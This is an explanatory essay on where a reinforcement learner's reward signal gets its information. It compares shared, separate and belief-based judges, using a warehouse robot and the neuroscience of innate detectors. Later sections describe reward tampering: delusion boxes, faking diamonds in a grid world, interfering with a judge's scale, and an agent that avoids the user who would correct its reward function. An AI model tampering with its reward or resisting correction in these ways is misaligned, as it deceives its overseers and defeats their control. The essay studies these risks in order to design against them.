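# Why a reward system might need its own separate perception of the world

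## The question and four ways to design the judge

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that produces more reward. Computing the reward requires information about what happened. Designers can take this information from the program's own senses and its internal picture of the world, or they can give the reward computation separate senses, usually much simpler ones. The choice matters because the program learns whatever behaviour is rewarded, including behaviour rewarded by mistake.

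The designers of a hypothetical warehouse robot with one arm and one camera want it to put boxes on a shelf, so they give it one point per box. Before the robot gets a point, something has to establish that a box is on the shelf, and the designers could arrange this in several quite different ways.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe nearly the same machine in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook on the subject. Their robot arm earns "+1 for each object successfully picked up and placed". In the textbook's formalism the reward arrives from outside, so there is no need to explain how success is detected. But physical robots have to get the reward from their own sensor readings, as *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) adds that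 scoring a task can be "a challenging perceptual problem of its own".

*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that pushes goods into fabric shelving in an Amazon warehouse. To find out how 100,000 attempts ended, the team combined automatic item tracking with human annotators who checked every outcome. They counted 85,859 successes and 3,767 cases in which something fell on the floor.

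### The parts of the robot

The *learner* is the part of the robot that changes with experience and chooses what to do. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose the next motor command based on the present situation. For example, if a box is in the gripper and the shelf is ahead, the policy may be to extend the arm. Many learners also have a *world model*, a learned internal representation of the surroundings that they use to predict and plan. The robot's world model might predict that a box released half over the edge will tip, and it can keep track of a box after the arm has blocked the camera's view. The model's running estimate of the situation is called its *belief*, a technical term that means something like "box on shelf, probability 0.9" and does not imply that the robot is conscious.

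The *judge* is whatever scores the learner, such as a few lines of code, a trained network, or a person. The *reward function* is the rule that turns what the judge perceives into the number the learner trains to increase.

The reward function is different from the *value function*, which belongs to the learner. The reward function supplies the training signal, and the value function predicts how much of that signal is still to come. If the remaining rewards are R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ, their sum G is the return, and the value of a situation s is the average return expected from there, v(s) = E[G | s]. When the gripper closes on a box, the robot has received no reward yet, but its value estimate rises because boxes in the gripper usually reach the shelf. If the box slips, the estimate falls. Training also corrects the value function by lowering its prediction when a predicted point does not come. This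 process does not correct the reward function, so if the judge rewards the robot for boxes that are not there, the value function will learn to predict those rewards accurately.

Roboticists use the word "reward" for both kinds of output. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 114 methods for judging robot behaviour. Some methods output whether the task is done. Others output how far along it is, which of two attempts is better, or the expected return, which is really a value.

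Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, so they place the reward computation outside the agent even when it runs on a computer inside the robot's body. This separation holds by definition in theory, but a designer has to achieve it physically. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, treat the reward as a process, with a reward function and a mechanism that collects sensory data for it. A capable robot might interfere with either one, which they call reward tampering. If j is the judge's observation of the warehouse, the reward is R(j), and the designer has to choose both the rule R and the source of j.

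### Four designs

The judge can use the same source of information as the robot or a separate one, and it can rely on something simple and fixed or on something learned.

| | Simple | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared with the robot** | A fixed rule on the robot's own camera image | A reading of the robot's belief that the box is on the shelf |
| **Separate from the robot** | A scale under the shelf | A separately trained vision model with its own camera |

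The fixed rule might count brown pixels in the part of the robot's camera image where the shelf appears, and give a point when there are enough. With uniform boxes, steady light and a clear view, it works from the first day without training. Sharing the camera also gives some protection because, as Everitt and colleagues observe, a learner that spoils a shared observation also spoils the information it needs for acting. A robot that covers its lens, for example, cannot find the next box. But a brown coat on the shelf still earns a point, and so does a photograph of a box stuck over one corner of the lens. Everitt and colleagues sketch a toy grid world in which the agent can do the equivalent, adding fake diamonds to its own field of view and collecting reward for them.

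Now suppose the robot slides a box behind a taller one. The pixel rule gives no reward. The robot's world model has tracked the push and assigns a 0.95 probability to the box being on the shelf, so a judge that uses this estimate rewards the robot correctly. *Dream to Remember* (2026) uses this kind of judge when a robot policy practices inside a world model. A small classifier on top of the model's frozen encoder predicts from the internal state whether the task is complete. The episode stops once the classifier's confidence passes 0.90, so that the policy can't keep collecting reward for a finished task.

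Such a reading can't be more accurate than the belief it comes from. *Dream to Remember* leaves out the classifier for a second world model, which was not accurate enough to train a policy inside. *WoVR* (2026) describes the danger of training inside a learned simulator. Prediction errors accumulate over a long imagined episode until the simulator produces a success that could not have happened, and the policy learns to aim for it. *WoVR* therefore starts imagined episodes close to the critical moment, so that errors have less time to accumulate.

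A scale under the shelf can judge the task by weight, without relying on an image or the robot's beliefs. A photograph weighs almost nothing, a hidden box weighs as much as a visible one, and the meaning of the reading doesn't change as the robot learns. Roboticists have used such devices for years; *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) lists scales under the objects and a motion sensor on a door handle. But the scale measures only weight, so the robot can also earn its point by resting its arm on the shelf. Each new task also needs new instruments, which *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) calls "a significant bottleneck".

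Simple physical sensors also miss things. Amazon's stowing robot uses force and torque sensing when inserting items, but soft or very thin ones barely register. Hudson and colleagues describe a soft toy in a plastic bag that caught on the bin, bent downwards, slid along the edge and fell, without producing a force signal the robot could easily interpret. These are the robot's own sensors, but a separate judge that used a scale would have similar trouble with a very light item.

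Amazon says its Just Walk Out shops, which used to combine cameras with weight sensors in the shelves, have moved to a newer model that uses cameras alone and performs as well as the older system, or better in some cases. This is evidence against using a scale, though perhaps not strong evidence. Shoppers aren't trained to maximise the system's output, so the comparison doesn't show how either design would hold up as a judge when a learner is trained to maximise its score.

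A separately trained vision model, with its own camera facing the shelf, can tell the right box from the wrong one, and a new task needs only a new written instruction. The best current models do well at grading whole attempts. Liang and colleagues tested 27 judges on 1,117 videos of real robots. Each of the three strongest gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt at a task at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half by chance. The judges are much less reliable at grading moment by moment. In one video, a robot that should be putting books back knocks the whole shelf over after about twenty seconds. Of the nine judges whose scores the survey plots for that video, five lowered their scores after the fall, and two finished with higher scores than before it.

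*RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model built for robots, scored some attempts too high and others too low. The model gave five out of five to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel, not clearly placed on it, and two out of five to an attempt in which the robot had opened the drawer.

### What "independent" can mean

An engineer would probably call both the scale and the outside vision model independent of the robot. Independence can apply to hardware, learned representations or errors, and a judge can have one kind without the others.

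Separate hardware means the judge has its own physical sensor, so a photograph stuck to the robot's lens does not affect it. A second viewpoint helps even when the model stays the same. Liang and colleagues tried five models that accept several synchronised cameras, and with all five, a poor main view plus two other views beat a good main view alone. Without the extra cameras, the judges could not report that they lacked the decisive view. Most of the models that compare two frames at a time still reported progress when the footage contained no evidence about the task.

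A judge has a separate learned representation if its way of dividing up the scene did not come from the learner's training. If the judge runs a frozen copy of the robot's own vision network on a second camera, its hardware is separate but its representation is still the robot's. A new network trained on the robot's camera feed has its own representation but shares the robot's hardware. Both shared and separate representations have practical advantages. According to Liang and colleagues, monitors that read the acting policy's internal features can signal a failure before it shows in the scene, but engineers have to refit them for every new policy. External monitors carry over from one policy to another.

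A designer usually hopes that the other kinds of separation will keep the judges' errors from coinciding. If two judges each wrongly reward 10 per cent of attempts, and their errors are unrelated, both will wrongly reward the same attempt only 1 per cent of the time, so giving a reward only when both approve removes most of the false rewards. If they err on the same attempts, adding the second judge leaves the figure at 10 per cent.

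A judge trained separately from the policy can still share its errors. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with a vision model called Robometer as the judge. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures from opening the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. With another vision model, RoboReward-8B, these failures rose by 11.6 points. They rose by only 1.6 points, well within the margin of error, when the reward came from the simulator's own measure of task completion, which works like a flawless sensor on the drawer. On a physical robot, the policies trained against Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 per cent of trials, up from 8.3 per cent before that training.

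Robometer would have passed a conventional accuracy check, because it scored a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time. Against wrong-drawer failures, however, the figure was 54 per cent, close to chance. Luo and colleagues trained against one judge at a time, so their result shows that the two models share a kind of mistake, but not how often they make it on the same video. Judges might share mistakes because they descend from the same model. Liang and colleagues warn that judges trained on labels from a vision-language model can learn that model's shortcuts.

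In Amazon's warehouse, adding a different kind of sensor reduced the average error in estimates of free shelf space. Estimates from the cameras alone were 36 millimetres too low on average. Estimates that also used touch data from the arm were off by 0.15 millimetres on average, although individual estimates still varied almost as widely.

### Three views and what divides them

The case for separate sensors comes largely from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who holds that the brain's mostly hard-wired, reward-giving parts need their own senses. Adam Marblestone restates this claim in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. On this view, the shelf should have its scale, or something like it. How strongly the brain supports the idea depends on how independent its innate detectors are. The idea's value to a designer also depends on how well a simple sensor works once a capable learner has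 had time to find its blind spots.

In Bill Hibbard's 2012 proposal, which Everitt and colleagues analyse, the judge reads the robot's belief, because a robot whose world model registers the photograph on the lens gains nothing from putting it there. This design is most attractive if learners often know things that no sensor shows. However, someone has to find "box on shelf" inside a learned world model, and the reading has to stay accurate while the model keeps changing and training rewards the learner based on that reading.

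The two can also work together. The simple sensor's weight readings train a predictor, or *learned assessor*, which takes the robot's world model as input. In time, the predictor may recognise a box on a shelf that has no scale. Byrnes also argues for this design, calling the predictors Thought Assessors, and thinks the built-in senses make it possible. In the warehouse, it matters a lot whether the predictor learns "there is a box on the shelf" or only "the scale will read heavy", because the robot could satisfy the second description by leaning on the shelf.

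## The argument for separate built-in sensors

Steven Byrnes bases his argument for separate senses on the brain, which he divides by how its parts become useful. More than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume belongs to what he calls the *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, the striatum, the cerebellum and, in his view, the amygdala. These parts learn from scratch. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* explains that their early signals are "random garbage" and gradually become useful as the animal learns during its lifetime. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the *steering subsystem*. Genes build its circuits, which contain species-specific rules, such as when to flinch and what to find rewarding.

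The learning subsystem corresponds to the warehouse robot's learner with its world model, and the steering subsystem contains the equivalent of the robot's judge. Byrnes thinks that different rewards largely explain why a squirrel's cortex becomes good at burying nuts and a human's at gaining status, although both run similar learning algorithms. In a 2025 essay in Asterisk, Adam Marblestone cites some anatomical support from Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution had built many special-purpose circuits there, though a variety of cell types doesn't show that the circuits are innate.

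Byrnes claims that each subsystem generally needs its own sensory processing, and he gives three pairs.

| Sense | Learning subsystem | Steering subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | Visual cortex | Superior colliculus, in the midbrain |
| Taste | Gustatory cortex | Gustatory nucleus of the medulla |
| Smell | Piriform cortex, amygdala and other areas | A little-known route through the "necklace glomeruli" |

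The pair for smell is the weakest. Byrnes later wrote a post about how smells reach the steering subsystem, *I’m confused about innate smell neuroanatomy*, and in *Excerpts from my neuroscience to-do list* he is still "mildly confused". *Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits* examines how one part of the amygdala controls innate reactions to odours, which is hard to reconcile with a scheme in which the amygdala learns from scratch.

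### The mouse and the dark shape

When a dark shape expands in the upper part of a mouse's field of view, it is often a bird coming down. A mouse that has to be caught before it learns this will not get to use the lesson, so the connection between the shape and running away has to exist already. Byrnes argues that the visual cortex cannot supply the detector:

1. The visual cortex learns from scratch, by finding patterns in whatever the eyes deliver.
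2. Some of its neurons may come to represent expanding dark shapes, but nothing settles in advance which ones, or whether any will.
3. Genes can only build a fixed connection between places that they can specify in advance.
4. So genes cannot connect the cortex's "expanding dark shape" neurons to escape, or to a reward signal.
5. An innate reaction to the shape therefore needs another detector, in a place that development does fix.

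For vision, Byrnes puts that detector in the superior colliculus.

The argument depends mostly on the premise of learning from scratch. Sharon Begley's article *In our messy reptilian brains* gives a reason to believe something like it: humans have about 23,000 genes and an estimated 500 trillion synapses, far too many for the genes to specify. But this doesn't settle the matter, because a few genes can lay down a large, orderly map. Chaudry's *Interdisciplinary research on mice maps olfactory system* describes one. The mouse's main smell pathway forms smooth gradients in the nose, and the olfactory bulb, the first stop in the brain, mirrors them. Genes can evidently specify locations this close to a sense organ. For the argument to work, this order must break down deeper in the brain, in the areas that represent things like birds.

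In 2022, Alex Turner's *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* extended the argument to a much wider range of concepts. Turner infers that no genetically fixed circuit can detect that a person is thinking about their family or believes that someone is cheating them, because these thoughts use learned concepts whose locations in the brain are unpredictable. A detector for cute faces, by contrast, could connect to the retinal ganglion cells, which carry signals out of the eye and are in a location that genes can specify.

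People born blind care about other people, even though their brains develop dramatically different functional areas. Turner uses this to answer the suggestion that learned concepts might reliably form in the same place, so that genes could target the usual location. In people born blind, a circuit wired to the usual location of "person" wouldn't find the concept, and they would lack any concern for others that depended on it. This is good evidence against a circuit that checks a fixed location, but it doesn't rule out one that searches. Genes might, for example, encode a few compressed pictures of trees and wire the circuit to whichever neuron responds to them most strongly. Turner at first gave workarounds of this general kind less than a 4 per cent chance of explaining how people come to care about others. For the related claim that genes have access to several interesting mental events,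 he raised his estimate to 8 per cent after a conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo and later lowered it to 3.

Two objections in the comments on Turner's essay are more specific. The first is that genes solve the problem by *proxy matching*, in which a crude innate circuit fires at roughly the right moments early in life and the brain then attaches the reaction to whichever learned concept fits. For example, a newly hatched chick has a circuit that responds to something like a large, moving thing nearby. This is normally a parent, and once the chick has learned to recognise its parents, it follows only them. Before then, it can imprint on a human or a glider. Turner replied that imprinting depends on things the senses detect directly, so the genes never had to locate a concept. The second objection is that genes act through the body. Circuits regulated hunger and fear before brains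 had a cortex, and the cortex learned to predict those bodily states, which tied its concepts to them.

Both objections may well count against Turner's broad conclusion about human values. They weaken the case for built-in sensors much less, because both mechanisms start from such sensors. The chick has a motion detector, and the second mechanism uses sensors of the body's own condition.

The argument also establishes only partial separation. Rafal explains in *Seeing without a Scene* that in all vertebrates visual signals go to the midbrain, where a frog's brain computes whether to turn towards small moving prey or away from a large looming shape. In mammals they also go to the visual cortex, which combines them with signals from the midbrain's colliculus. So the mouse has two ways of processing what it sees but only one pair of eyes, and a smear on the eye could distort the input to both.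 The scale under the warehouse shelf has its own hardware, so it is more independent of the robot's camera than the mouse's colliculus is of its retina.

### Before anything has been learned

Even if genes could target the right neurons in an adult cortex, a young animal would have to survive until those neurons existed. Marblestone points out that the colliculus can react to a face before the cortex has learned what faces look like. The innate detector can be crude. As Byrnes understands the research, the one for human faces responds to roughly three dark blobs in a triangle.

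Other innate responses need no template. In *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence*, Byrnes describes one such response, the orienting reflex, which turns the eyes and head towards an unexpected sound, flash or touch. He stresses that such brainstem algorithms are not learning algorithms.

Simple signals like these can start a chain of learning. Marblestone's essay describes a 2012 computational model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that begins with a detector for one object setting another in motion. The model labels the likely mover as a "hand". It can then use an innate face detector to find the eyes, and learn the direction of gaze from the assumption that people tend to look towards their hands. Nobody has to specify where "hand" or "gaze" is found among the model's learned representations.

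Byrnes also applies the argument to places. A camouflaged animal in front of the wrong background may get no warning of its mistake until a predator attacks, and by then it may be too late to learn. A crude visual preference for the right background would reward the animal for standing in a safer spot long before any attack. He discusses this in the comments on *Is RL involved in sensory processing?*, where a critic argues that infants attend to whatever improves their predictions most, and that this curiosity explains nearly everything, including why babies prefer speech to birdsong. Byrnes replies that a newborn can't yet tell which of the two will be worth the effort, though he admits that he hasn't reviewed the research on speech in depth. The critic allows that some simple innate biases remain, such as a liking for sweetness.

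Byrnes himself, however, thinks that an artificial system could probably do without an innate curiosity drive once it had learned that looking for information is useful. A built-in sensor might likewise be needed at the start but matter less later.

### Seeing what pays

Byrnes also argues against using reward to train perception, because this would lead to what he calls "wishful thinking". If a brain found ocean views rewarding, and that reward also trained its vision, the brain would drift towards seeing every view as an ocean view.

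A little algebra shows where the problem comes from. Suppose that the warehouse robot's reward is its own belief b that a box is on the shelf, and that one set of adjustable numbers, θ, controls both its behaviour and its perception. If p(x) is the probability that the robot brings about situation x, the average reward is J = Σ p(x)·b(x). Both p and b depend on θ, so a small change in θ alters the average in two ways:

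dJ/dθ = Σ (dp/dθ)·b(x) + Σ p(x)·(db/dθ)

The first sum reflects behaviour. It is positive when the robot gets into more situations in which it believes a box is on the shelf, usually by shelving boxes. The second sum reflects wishful thinking. It is positive when the robot becomes more confident that a box is on the shelf in the same situations, although no box has moved. If a scale supplies the reward, its reading replaces b(x) and doesn't depend on θ, so the second sum is zero.

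The critic pointed out that DeepMind's Atari-playing program trained its vision from the game score and worked well. Byrnes answered that the score comes from the game, not from the program's own perception. If the program wrongly classifies its situation as safe, it still falls into the snake pit, and training then corrects the error. Byrnes has since learned that reward signals do reach the inferotemporal cortex, a higher visual area, so he now limits his claim to low-level sensory processing. He also warns readers not to assume he still endorses everything in the post.

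It is hard to establish whether reward trains early vision directly. In one experiment, macaques looked at coloured dots worth different amounts of reward, and neurons in their primary visual cortex responded differently depending on the dots' value. Byrnes attributes this to attention, since the monkeys had reason to look harder at the more valuable dots. The effect also appeared after about the same delay as effects of attention, and in many of the same neurons.

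There is clearer evidence in humans that wanting something can change how people judge what they see. In an experiment published in 2019, thirty people in a brain scanner looked at pictures that blended a face with a scene, and judged which was stronger. Each correct answer earned 10 cents. Before each picture appeared, a teammate or an opponent bet 40 cents on whether it would be more face or more scene. The participant won 40 cents if a teammate was right or an opponent was wrong, and lost 40 cents otherwise. The actual mixture in the picture settled every bet, so participants could earn the most by ignoring the bets and answering accurately.

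Participants reported "scene" more often when a teammate had bet on a scene, and less often when an opponent had. If this bias came only from reading the word "scene", both bets would have shifted answers in the same direction. People with a stronger bias earned less (correlation −0.49), and the bias appeared again in 28 other people tested outside the scanner.

*A neurocomputational account of motivated seeing* reviews the long dispute over whether wishes change what people see or only what they report. The 2019 experimenters tried to separate the two with a model in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold for one answer. A wish could give the preferred answer a head start, which would be a response bias, or make evidence for it build up faster, which would suggest a perceptual bias. Faster build-up accounted for most of the improvement in the model's fit. With neither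 bias, the model scored 12,735 on a measure where lower is better, compared with 12,619 with only the head start, 12,546 with only the faster build-up, and 12,535 with both.

The scans showed a bias in the same direction. A classifier trained to tell faces from scenes by activity in visual areas was biased towards whichever the participant hoped to see. The average effect was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), but people with a larger bias in their brain activity also had a larger bias in their answers (a correlation of 0.69).

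This supports Byrnes only indirectly, because the participants' hopes affected their perception within seconds, perhaps through attention, whereas he is concerned with rewards that retrain perception over a long period. Still, a reward system that got its information from these people's visual areas would have picked up some of the bias, even though the payments gave them an incentive to see accurately.

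Byrnes pairs the built-in senses with learned assessors because he thinks simple sensors are not enough. He gives the example of opening a report card full of top grades, which feels rewarding only because the cortex can work out what the card means. "Your brainstem superior colliculus can't read English!" he writes. Marblestone gives a similar example in Patel's interview *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. He imagines his embarrassment if the AI researcher Yann LeCun heard him describe LeCun's theory badly, even though no innate detector responds to LeCun.

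### Linden's objection

The neuroscientist David Linden considers the same pairs of systems badly designed. In *The Brain is a ‘Freaking Mess’*, he says of the brain's two visual and two auditory systems, "No engineer ever would have designed it like this." The brain has to fuse the two streams to produce behaviour, which he calls "a total kluge", although he grants that it works pretty well. On this view, evolution adds parts to solve immediate problems and seldom removes the old ones.

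Begley's article on Linden's book illustrates this with *blindsight*. Some people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing, yet many can reach for an object and grasp it on the first try. Linden attributes this to a midbrain visual system, shared by humans and frogs, that survives beneath the newer cortex.

Byrnes replies that the two systems do different jobs. One has a fixed layout, so genes can connect it to fixed reactions, and the other can learn about things that aren't encoded in the genes. He would put both into an artificial mind. He also disputes the history, since the earliest vertebrates already had a forerunner of the cortex about half a billion years ago. The arrangement also occurs in invertebrates. In fruit flies, smell signals go both to the mushroom body, which learns, and to a separate region called the lateral horn.

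Byrnes's argument is stronger than Linden's for animals. A structure isn't redundant just because it is old, and in blindsight the midbrain system guides action when the cortex cannot. But Byrnes assumes a designer who must fix all the wiring before the learner has learned anything. Genes have to do this, but engineers often don't, and Linden has in mind an engineer who can start from scratch with plenty of time.

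### What carries over to AI

Before training starts, an engineer faces nearly the same problem as the genome. Turner imagines wanting an AI to value trees and giving it a goal that counts the trees in its world model. Nobody can write that code in advance, because nobody knows which parts of the network will represent trees, or how. Byrnes likewise says that programmers can't easily write motivation code that refers to a concept the system hasn't learned yet.

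After training, the engineer can collect a few thousand images with and without a box on the shelf, record the network's internal activity for each, and fit a probe, a small classifier that detects the box from that activity. If she then freezes the network, the concept's location in it will not change. The task-completion classifier in *Dream to Remember*, which reads a world model's frozen encoder, works much like this. The argument from unknown locations therefore fails for a finished, frozen network, because the engineer can find a concept from examples and, unlike genes, doesn't have to specify the wiring beforehand.

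The argument for separate sensors regains some force when the learner keeps changing. A probe that was accurate at first may later track something else, much as the internal monitors that Liang and colleagues describe need refitting for every new policy. How much this matters depends on what sort of AI people build. Marblestone observes that current models' knowledge is fixed once training ends. If large language models turn out to be sufficient, he says, Byrnes's picture of the brain has little relevance to AI safety. Byrnes expects AI to move to brain-like systems that never stop learning, but the case for built-in sensors in AI shouldn't rest on that forecast alone.

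The argument from early learning is also weaker for AI systems. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text before anyone trains it with rewards, so the concepts a judge needs already exist when that training begins. A program in a simulator can also make a fatal mistake a million times and start again. A physical robot that learned from nothing near people or expensive equipment would be more like the young mouse, because its early mistakes could do real harm.

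The argument from wishful thinking carries over best to robots, because it doesn't depend on genes. Wishful thinking can arise in any system where training adjusts the perception that supplies the reward. Engineers can prevent it without a scale, either by taking the reward from a frozen copy of the perceptual network or by stopping training from adjusting perception to raise the reward. Many standard algorithms already treat each reward as a given number and so leave out the second sum in the equation above. The robot may still learn to bring about situations that its perception gets wrong, since that effect belongs to the first sum, which concerns behaviour.

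A separate judge also doesn't have to be simple. Genes can only provide detectors that they can specify without any learning, but the warehouse designers can use the separately trained vision model.

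## Reward tampering and the argument for rewarding what the agent believes

A robot that learns well enough may find that interfering with its judge is an easier way to score than shelving boxes. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this. The first, *reward-function tampering*, changes the rule that computes the reward. The designers assume, for example, that the robot won't alter the judge's code or interfere with the feedback that trains the judge, and the robot tampers when it breaks one of these assumptions. Something similar is possible in some versions of a Super Mario game, where a bug lets a particular sequence of moves run arbitrary code. A capable player could use this to set the score directly.

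*Reward-input tampering* changes what the judge perceives without changing the rule. Some change is normal, since the camera's view of the shelf changes whenever the robot turns its head. The robot tampers when it makes the judge's input relate to the facts in a way the designers didn't intend, for example by sticking a photograph of a box on the lens. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

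Neither kind of tampering occurred when the brown coat earned a point from the pixel rule. The camera showed the coat correctly, but the rule was bad. Everitt and colleagues leave bad rules out of their analysis, so designers who prevented all tampering would still have to work out what to reward. A robot that rests its arm on the scale is harder to classify, because it depends on what the designers intended.

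The analysis concerns incentives. An agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can do so and the event would raise its reward. The analysis does not address whether a particular system would notice the opportunity and take it.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate function tampering with a grid world in which two special tiles control the reward values of rocks and diamonds. Stepping on a tile switches its object's value between −1 and +1. The designers want diamonds, but the reward rule initially rewards rocks, and a visit to the user corrects it. A standard learner sets both values to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

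As a remedy, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 that the agent score its imagined futures with its current reward function, so that a later change to the function gains it nothing. If the agent takes into account that it will later follow the changed function, it tries to protect the current one. In the grid, it avoids the user, who would correct the function, and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though the current function will always guide it, it has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects the function and the agent ends up collecting diamonds.

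### The delusion box

In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described an extreme case of input tampering, a *delusion box* that sits between the world and the agent's senses. The agent chooses a program d, and when the world sends an observation o, the agent receives d(o) instead. Bill Hibbard recounts their argument in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). An agent that maximises reward will use the box, because with it the agent gets the highest reward, 1, at every step, while its average without the box is lower. Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau wrote their arguments formally but did not give complete proofs.

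*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates the inner reward ř, which the agent never sees, from the observed reward r = d(ř). If the agent alters its sensor so that it always outputs 1, then r = 1 whatever ř is. An agent that ranks outcomes by r therefore has no reason to prefer an accurate sensor.

Giving the agent an aim other than reward doesn't necessarily help. An agent that tries to predict its observations also gains from the box, because the box's output is easier to predict than the world. However, as Hibbard explains in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), an agent that seeks knowledge may prefer the real world, since it has little to learn from a program it supplied itself.

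As a remedy, Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the reward be based on the agent's learned model of the world. He gives the example of his dogs, whose well-being he judges by his mental model of them rather than by his observations. Observations still keep the model connected to reality, but they no longer determine the reward directly.

### Fake diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a second grid world. The agent pushes objects by walking into them, and its task is to push a diamond into a goal area. This takes two moves from the starting position, one up and one to the right. The agent sees only four tiles at a time. The reward function has the same limited view and bases the reward on the number of diamonds in the latest observation of the goal area.

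Each visit to a special tile adds a fake diamond to part of the agent's view, where it stays as the agent moves. Four fakes fill the view, and a fifth visit removes them all. The agent gets the most reward by adding four fakes and then going to the goal area.

In the intended route to reward, an action moves the diamond, the observation shows its new position, and the reward function gives reward based on that observation. Tampering opens a second route, in which an action alters the view, and the resulting observation produces reward regardless of the diamond's real position. The reward function receives only the observation, which shows diamonds in the goal area in both cases.

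Everitt and colleagues don't give totals, but four visible tiles imply up to 4 points per step for faking, compared with 1 for the real diamond. Suppose faking takes 14 moves to set up and honest work takes 2. In an episode of N steps, honest work earns N − 2 points and faking earns 4(N − 14), so faking earns more in any episode longer than 18 steps. Over 100 steps, honest work earns 98 points and faking earns 344.

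| What the agent does | Real diamonds in the goal area | Reward per step, based on the observation | Reward per step, based on an accurate belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the diamond in | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adds four fakes and goes to the goal area | 0 | Up to 4 | 0 |

The last column assumes that the world model keeps track of the real diamond behind the fakes. Everitt and colleagues argue that training encourages this. The agent sees the diamond before it tampers with anything and can clear its view later, so a model trained to predict future observations does better if it keeps track of where the diamond is. If the fakes could never come off, later observations might no longer depend on the real diamond, and training would do little to encourage the model to track it.

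There is also a more general reason why an agent that plans ahead can't expect to profit by fooling itself. Let b be the probability that the warehouse robot will assign to "box on shelf" after its next observation. If the robot updates its beliefs correctly, then the average b it should expect from a plan is the probability that the plan leaves a box on the shelf:

E[b | plan] = P(box on shelf | plan)

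Sticking a photograph on the lens doesn't change the right-hand side, so it doesn't change the left-hand side either.

This protection depends on how the designers turn belief into reward. Suppose the robot gets a full point whenever b is above 0.5, and b is now 0.6. If it covers its lens, b stays at 0.6 and it keeps the point. If it looks and finds out for certain, there is a 40 per cent chance that the shelf is empty and it loses the point. The threshold therefore rewards the robot for not looking. A reward equal to b would average 0.6 whether or not the robot looked.

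The protection also depends on planning. A robot that learns purely by trial and error doesn't compare forecasts before it acts, so it can still learn to seek out situations it misperceives, such as an odd camera angle that makes an empty shelf look full.

### The case against separate sensors

When a robot and its judge share a camera, the robot can't spoil the judge's view without spoiling its own, which discourages tampering. This is an argument against giving the judge a separate sensor, such as the scale under the shelf, because the robot could then spoil the judge's information and keep its own. Everitt and colleagues point out that losing this restraint increases the overall incentive to tamper.

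Let g be the extra reward the robot gets from deceiving the judge, and c the reward it loses by acting on worse information. If the robot and the judge share a camera, tampering benefits the robot only if g is greater than c. If the judge uses a separate scale, c is zero, because a robot that leaves a heavy tool on the scale can still see as well as before. Tampering then benefits the robot whenever g is worth the effort.

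This is a serious objection, and it applies to the separate vision model as much as to the scale. How much it matters depends on what the robot still needs to see. In the diamond grid, the agent shares its view with the reward function, but its best policy is still to tamper, because it needs its camera for little except getting to the goal area. A photograph over one corner of the lens might also interfere very little with the warehouse robot's work. Sharing a view discourages tampering most when the robot needs new information to earn each point, for example when it has to find another box.

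An instrumental goal also requires the ability to cause the event, and separate sensors may limit that ability. The robot can always reach its own lens, but the designers might put the scale's electronics where the arm can't reach them. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will work indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. Physical isolation may still be enough for a robot with one arm and a narrow job.

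The brain's arrangement largely avoids the objection. A mouse's colliculus and visual cortex share one pair of eyes, so a mouse that shut them to avoid alarming shapes would also be unable to see where it was going. Engineers could copy this by giving the judge its own fixed processing of the robot's camera feed. The robot would then have a similar reason not to block its camera, but a single photograph could deceive both the robot and the judge.

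### What a belief-based reward requires

Everitt and colleagues make four numbered claims about input tampering. Claim 6 is that a standard reinforcement learner may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its inputs, as the diamond grid shows.

According to Claim 7, designers can avoid the problem by scoring the agent's whole history of actions and observations, as long as some deterministic policy reliably does the task. In the grid, such a reward function would give reward only if the agent moved up, moved right and then stopped. This shows that a safe reward function exists, but the method is hardly practical, because anyone who could write that rule could program the moves directly.

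Claims 8 and 9 concern belief-based rewards and what happens when the world model changes. A belief is stored as numbers, and their meaning depends on the model that produced them. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a world with two possible states, where one model represents 90 per cent confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1) and another represents it as (0.1, 0.9).

Suppose that state 1 is "box on shelf", state 2 is "shelf empty", and the reward is the first number in the pair. A robot that is 90 per cent sure the box is on the shelf gets 0.9 with the first model but 0.1 with the second, although the shelf, the evidence and the robot's confidence are the same. With the second model, it can get 0.9 by being confident that the shelf is empty, so it has a reason to take boxes off. Ordinary further training of the world model could cause this change without any tampering. In a large network,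 the change would probably be messier than two numbers swapping places, and harder to notice.

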